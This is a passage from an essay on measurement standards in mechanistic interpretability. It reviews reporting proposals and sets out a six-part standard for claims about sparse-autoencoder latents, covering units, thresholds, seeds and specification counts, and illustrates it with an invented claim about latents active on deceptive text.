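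Researchers can fill in the last field by running van der Ben and colleagues' Stability Check, which repeats the evaluation several times while changing only one factor. The intraclass correlation (ICC) across runs should be at least 0.5, and the overlap between the runs' lists of top-scoring latents should be at least twice what chance would produce. The default is to vary the random draw of example texts, because this takes few resources and the draw often causes the most instability. All four scores that van der Ben and colleagues studied fail this check, since none had an ICC above 0.35 across draws in either model.

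The checklist has no field for the model that scores the labels, the activation threshold or the unit of strength.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue for a broader system, with tools that trace each claim to its evidence, a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results, and guidelines that develop from those discussions. One draft guideline is to report interventions, ablation settings, thresholds, datasets and code in enough detail for an auditor to recompute the results.

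They illustrate an audit with an imagined study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study identifies important components by restoring each one's normal activation in a corrupted prompt and measuring the probability of the label "urgent". The auditors reproduce the main results and find no fault with the prompts, but they reject the conclusion because of the metric. Suppose that restoring a component raises the probability of "urgent" from 20% to 30% and of "non-urgent" from 20% to 40%, while unrelated words become less likely. This shifts the decision towards "non-urgent", even though the component seems to support "urgent" when only that label's probability is measured. The difference between the two labels' logits would have shown the shift, because it falls from 0 to −0.29.

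For causal claims, *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes that authors state in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one assumption or say what would count against it, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section listing such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They also report finding no such section in a sample of 30 papers, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so this adds little evidence.

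Hu and colleagues would rather researchers apply principles repeatedly than follow a static checklist. They start from the principle that measurement choices are part of the evidence for any claim about a mechanism. They also recommend looking for what stays the same across conditions, even if it isn't what the researchers first studied. They cite work in which separately trained SAEs learned different latents that spanned similar subspaces. In that case, a claim about the subspace would be safer than one about a single latent.

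### A six-part standard

None of these proposals includes a rule for arbitrary units or coordinates. The standard below combines the proposals with measurement theory and the experiments on steering, labels and circuits. It is new, and no journal or research group has adopted it.

To see how it works, suppose a paper on a language model contains this invented claim:

> Latent A responds twice as strongly as latent B to deceptive text and is active on 3% of it.

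The authors used one SAE at layer 20. On tokens from deceptive text, the mean raw strength was 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B. They counted A as active when its raw strength was above 1.

**1. A paper should state its claim and the type of scale the claim assumes.** "Twice as strongly" compares two latents, so it requires a ratio scale with a unit that both latents share. "Active on 3%" is a share of tokens, but the threshold for counting the latent as active has a unit. The paper should also define "responds to". If the phrase means only that the latent is active on such text, the claim is about association, and Lin and Liu's rules for causal claims don't apply. Without a comparison with honest text, the claim also doesn't justify calling A a "deception latent".

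> On tokens from deceptive text, mean strength is 0.10 for latent A and 0.05 for latent B, a ratio of 2. Latent A's strength is above 1 on 3% of these tokens.

**2. A paper should list the changes that shouldn't affect the finding, and check that they don't.** For this claim, they are rotating the residual stream, rescaling the whole stream, and rescaling each latent separately. The ratio of 2 is not invariant to the last change, because B's unit is arbitrary and changing it can make the ratio 1.

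Comparing the lengths of the latents' contributions (strength multiplied by decoder length) solves this. If the decoder directions have lengths of 0.8 for A and 1.0 for B, the mean contributions are 0.08 and 0.05, a ratio of 1.6. All three changes leave this ratio the same, because rotation preserves lengths and the scale factors cancel in both kinds of rescaling.

If a pipeline has too many steps for algebra to be practical, the authors can instead run it on a rotated or rescaled copy of the model, as Karasan did, with the SAE's weights adjusted to match. This also catches programming errors that a proof would miss.

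> On deceptive text, latent A's mean contribution is 1.6 times as long as latent B's. Latent A's contribution is longer than 0.8 on 3% of tokens.

**3. A paper should report its units and the lengths needed to convert them.** A length of 0.8 could be large in one model and negligible in another, so the paper should give the average length of the residual stream at that layer, the decoder lengths, and any scaling of the activations before they enter the SAE. If the average residual length is 80, the threshold of 0.8 is 1% of it. Wu, Zhao and Chen's protocol for steering uses the same kind of normalization. Readers can then convert the figures to the unit they prefer. For example, a contribution of 1% of 80, divided by A's decoder length of 0.8, gives the raw strength of 1.

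> On deceptive text, latent A's mean contribution is 1.6 times as long as latent B's. On 3% of tokens, latent A's contribution is longer than 1% of the average residual length.

**4. A paper should report a curve across thresholds instead of a result at one threshold, and state the range over which the conclusion holds.** The authors already have the strengths, so they can recount at other thresholds without running the model again.

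| Threshold, as a share of the average residual length | Deceptive tokens on which A exceeds it | Deceptive tokens on which B exceeds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 3% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A is active more often than B at every threshold tested from 0.5% to 4%, but B is active more often when any strength above zero counts as active. The authors should explain why they chose this range, ideally before seeing the results. Otherwise they could leave out thresholds until the conclusion held at all the remaining ones.

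> On deceptive text, latent A's mean contribution is 1.6 times as long as latent B's. Latent A is active on 5%, 3% and 0.4% of tokens at thresholds of 0.5%, 1% and 4% of the average residual length, respectively. It is active more often than latent B at every threshold tested in this range, but less often at a threshold of zero.

**5. A paper should compare the variation across choices with the variation across random seeds.** Suppose researchers train four more SAEs with different seeds and find counterparts of both latents in three of them. Across those three and the original SAE, the ratio of contributions is 1.1, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.9, and A's share of tokens at the 1% threshold ranges from 2.4% to 3.5%.

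The share depends much more on the threshold than on the seed, so the paper needs to report the curve. The ratio varies so much between seeds that "A contributes more than B" is a safer conclusion than any particular value. The paper should also say that the comparison isn't possible in one of the five SAEs, which lacks a counterpart for at least one of the latents.

The claim determines what researchers should compare across seeds. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes claims about what a component does, where it is, when it develops in training, how it interacts with other components, and what region of weight space it occupies. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia model. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all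 four sizes, but their positions varied considerably more between runs than their timing did. Using a different measure of attention changed the conclusions about position but not those about timing. Trott reports this check in a footnote, so papers can include one without using much space.

Changing the seed can't replace the test in step 2. Karasan's pipeline produced the same decisions with a new seed but often produced different ones after a rotation.

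> In four of five SAEs, latents A and B both have counterparts, and A's mean contribution to deceptive text is 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as B's. At a threshold of 1% of the average residual length, A is active on 2.4% to 3.5% of tokens. In the original SAE, this share falls from 5% to 0.4% as the threshold rises from 0.5% to 4%.

**6. When an analysis involves several choices, the paper should report the share of specifications that support the claim.** Suppose researchers could reasonably average over tokens or over whole texts, measure contributions by length or as a share of each token's own residual, include or exclude the first token of each text, and use any of three rules to resolve disagreements about which texts are deceptive. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 specifications. A contributes more than B in 22 of them. The other two average over whole texts and use the loosest rule for what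 counts as deceptive. A contributes at least twice as much as B in only three of the 24.

It helps to count separately how many combinations of choices support each version of a claim, because some versions may hold more widely than others. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a study of whether countries that trade more with China also publish more news about it. The estimated effect was positive in all 144 combinations they tried, but the uncertainty interval included zero in some of them.

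With all six steps applied, the invented claim becomes:

> Latent A contributes more than latent B to the reconstruction of deceptive text in 22 of 24 specifications, and at least twice as much in three of them. In the main specification, it contributes 1.6 times as much. This ratio ranges from 1.1 to 1.9 across the four of five SAEs that have counterparts of both latents. Latent A is active on 5% of deceptive tokens when the threshold is 0.5% of the average residual length, 3% when it is 1%, and 0.4% when it is 4%.

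This is much longer than the original, but an abstract could drop the word "twice", state only that A usually contributes more than B to deceptive text, and leave the numbers to the results section.

### Which alternatives belong in the count?

How informative a share such as 22 out of 24 is depends on which specifications were included. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) warns that with a few poor options, unjustified specifications can quickly outnumber justified ones. If an analysis involves five choices with two options each, and only one option per choice is justified, then one of the 32 combinations (3%) is fully justified.

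One simulation generated data on 300 people in which inflammation increased depression, with a standardized effect of 0.20. Combining 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers gave 1,216 specifications. The median effect across them was 0.01, and only 27% of the results were statistically significant, so a reader would probably conclude that inflammation had no effect.

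Half of the specifications controlled for fatigue, which hid the real effect. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue. Among equally tired people, those with less inflammation therefore tend to be more depressed, because their fatigue must have another cause. Many specifications also relied on a single, unreliable measure of inflammation. When Del Giudice and Gangestad kept only the six specifications they could justify, all six showed a significant effect, with a median of 0.15.

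However, they knew which causal model had generated the data. Under a rival model, in which inflammation causes depression partly through fatigue, controlling for fatigue would be correct. Six specifications based on that model had a median effect of −0.02, and the observed data couldn't show which model was right. Removing poor specifications therefore identified the assumption that the answer depends on, but didn't settle the question.

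Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend pooling options only when there is good reason to think them equivalent. If one option is better, researchers should use it. If they can't tell, they should explore the options separately. This advice also works for interpretability:

- A model and its rotated copy are provably equivalent. If they give different results, the measure depends on the coordinates, and researchers should fix it instead of averaging over rotations.
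- Raw strength is worse than contribution length for comparing two latents, so it doesn't belong in the count. Suppose the authors of the invented claim added 24 specifications based on raw strength, and an arbitrary choice of unit put B ahead in all of them. Support for the claim would fall from 92% to 46%, although nothing about the network had changed.
- Zero ablation and mean ablation can answer different questions about a circuit, and different samples of text can concern different facts. Results for these should appear separately.
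- There is often no way to tell which of several thresholds is best, which is why a curve is more useful than an average over thresholds.

*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers should judge whole specifications as well as individual options. An aggressive rule for removing outliers and a complex statistical model may each be reasonable, but using both on a small sample can produce unstable results. The paper's test is whether researchers could defend the specification to reviewers if it were the only one they reported.

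This gives authors a lot of discretion, which they could use to get the answer they want. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that authors have to publish their reasons for including or excluding each option. Linde and colleagues recommend choosing the specifications before running them, because the selection is also flexible. They also want authors to report combinations that fail to run or produce no result, which would include the 52% of Mahale's specifications that yielded no circuit.

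Another safeguard is to have other people judge the options. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that extracts the choices from a collection of analyses and links each one to the code behind it. The tool doesn't show how any single option affects the result, so reviewers can't favour the options that lead to a particular answer.

All 24 specifications use the same model and texts, so they aren't independent evidence. Even with a well-chosen list, then, 92% isn't the probability that the claim is true.

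### Pass marks are thresholds too

The Stability Check's pass marks are open to the same criticism as any other cut-off. The requirement that overlap be at least twice the chance level is especially easy to meet. Suppose each run ranks the same 250 latents, and any two top-ten lists share only one. That overlap is about 2.5 times the chance level, so the evaluation would pass even though nine of the ten "best" latents change from one run to the next.

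Authors should report the ICC and overlap values, not just whether they passed the threshold. Van der Ben and colleagues accept that an ICC below their usual standard can be adequate for some purposes. Comparing averages over many latents may be one of them.

Some decisions have to be yes or no, such as whether a regulator should accept a description of a circuit. Under Mahale's acceptance rule, the pass mark depends on how much disagreement the regulator will tolerate. Choosing that tolerance is still a judgement, but the person who bears the consequences makes it openly and in advance.

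### Stable measures can be wrong

A measure can give the same result under every choice and still not measure what researchers think it does. Jedryszek and Crook found an example in their odd-one-out test, which they meant to show whether a latent responds to a recognizable pattern. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right in 36.3% of 5,640 trials, slightly more often than the language model judge (34.3%). Of the 17 latents that passed with the language model, 16 also passed with the rule.

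Repeating the test with new random seeds wouldn't reveal this problem, because the judge could rely on amino acids every time. Jedryszek and Crook instead compared the latents' labels with existing biological annotations. All 17 labels gave the right type of amino acid, but the context they gave for it, such as being part of a zinc-binding site, matched the annotations in only 11 of the 16 testable cases.

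The six-part standard can show that a finding depends on an arbitrary choice, but it can't show that a stable finding is correct. Van der Ben and colleagues likewise call passing their check a minimum condition for reliable comparison. Lan and colleagues suggest two further tests. One is to try the method on a network whose mechanism is already known, such as a transformer compiled from a program. The other is to run it on a network with randomized weights. If the method still finds a convincing explanation there, it can't be trusted.

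### Cost, discovery and two versions of the standard

The first four steps need only some algebra, a few vector lengths, a recount of stored strengths and, at most, another run on a transformed model. Training more SAEs and running many specifications can take a lot of compute. Jedryszek and Crook, for instance, expect that training the extra SAEs for their stability filter would have taken more compute than the filter saved in a study of that size.

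Linde and colleagues suggest a less demanding "mini-multiverse", in which researchers choose a few of the most important combinations in advance. AI may also make a multiverse easier to run. Balaji and colleagues note that AI agents can now generate hundreds of complete analyses of one dataset. But people still have to decide which analyses are sound.

Another objection is that strict standards could discourage exploration. Someone looking through thousands of latents shouldn't have to run 24 specifications on each one. Lan and colleagues agree that a young field needs freedom to explore, and want guidelines to cover only minimal requirements. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Lin and Liu similarly worry that authors will fill required sections with standard phrases, and suggest that reviewers look for real assumptions and tests.

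The best way to protect exploration is to apply the standard to published claims instead of whole projects, and to ask for more evidence when more depends on the claim. The observation that latent A often fires on deceptive text needs very little evidence, but a claim that A can serve as an alarm for deception needs much more, because someone may rely on it. The table sets out a lighter version of the standard for exploratory papers and a fuller one for monitoring systems, safety assessments and comparisons between models.

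| Step | Lighter version | Fuller version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim and scale | One sentence | The same, plus the assumptions behind any causal claim |
| Changes that shouldn't matter | A short algebraic argument or one rescaling test | Algebra where possible, plus tests on rotated and rescaled copies of the model |
| Units | Average residual length and the decoder lengths of the latents discussed | The same, plus lengths for all latents and the code to convert them |
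| Threshold | Results at three thresholds | A full curve over a range chosen in advance |
| Random seeds | Several random draws of text | Several SAEs and, where available, several training runs of the model |
| Specifications | None, or a few chosen in advance | A justified list chosen in advance, with all failures reported |

Under the lighter version, the invented claim could read: "In one SAE, latent A's mean contribution to deceptive text is 1.6 times as long as latent B's. A is active on 5%, 3% and 1.2% of tokens at thresholds of 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the average residual length. We have not tested other SAEs." A paper that used several draws of text would also give the range of each figure. An exploratory paper has room for these sentences, and they give another team enough detail to repeat the measurement in a different SAE.
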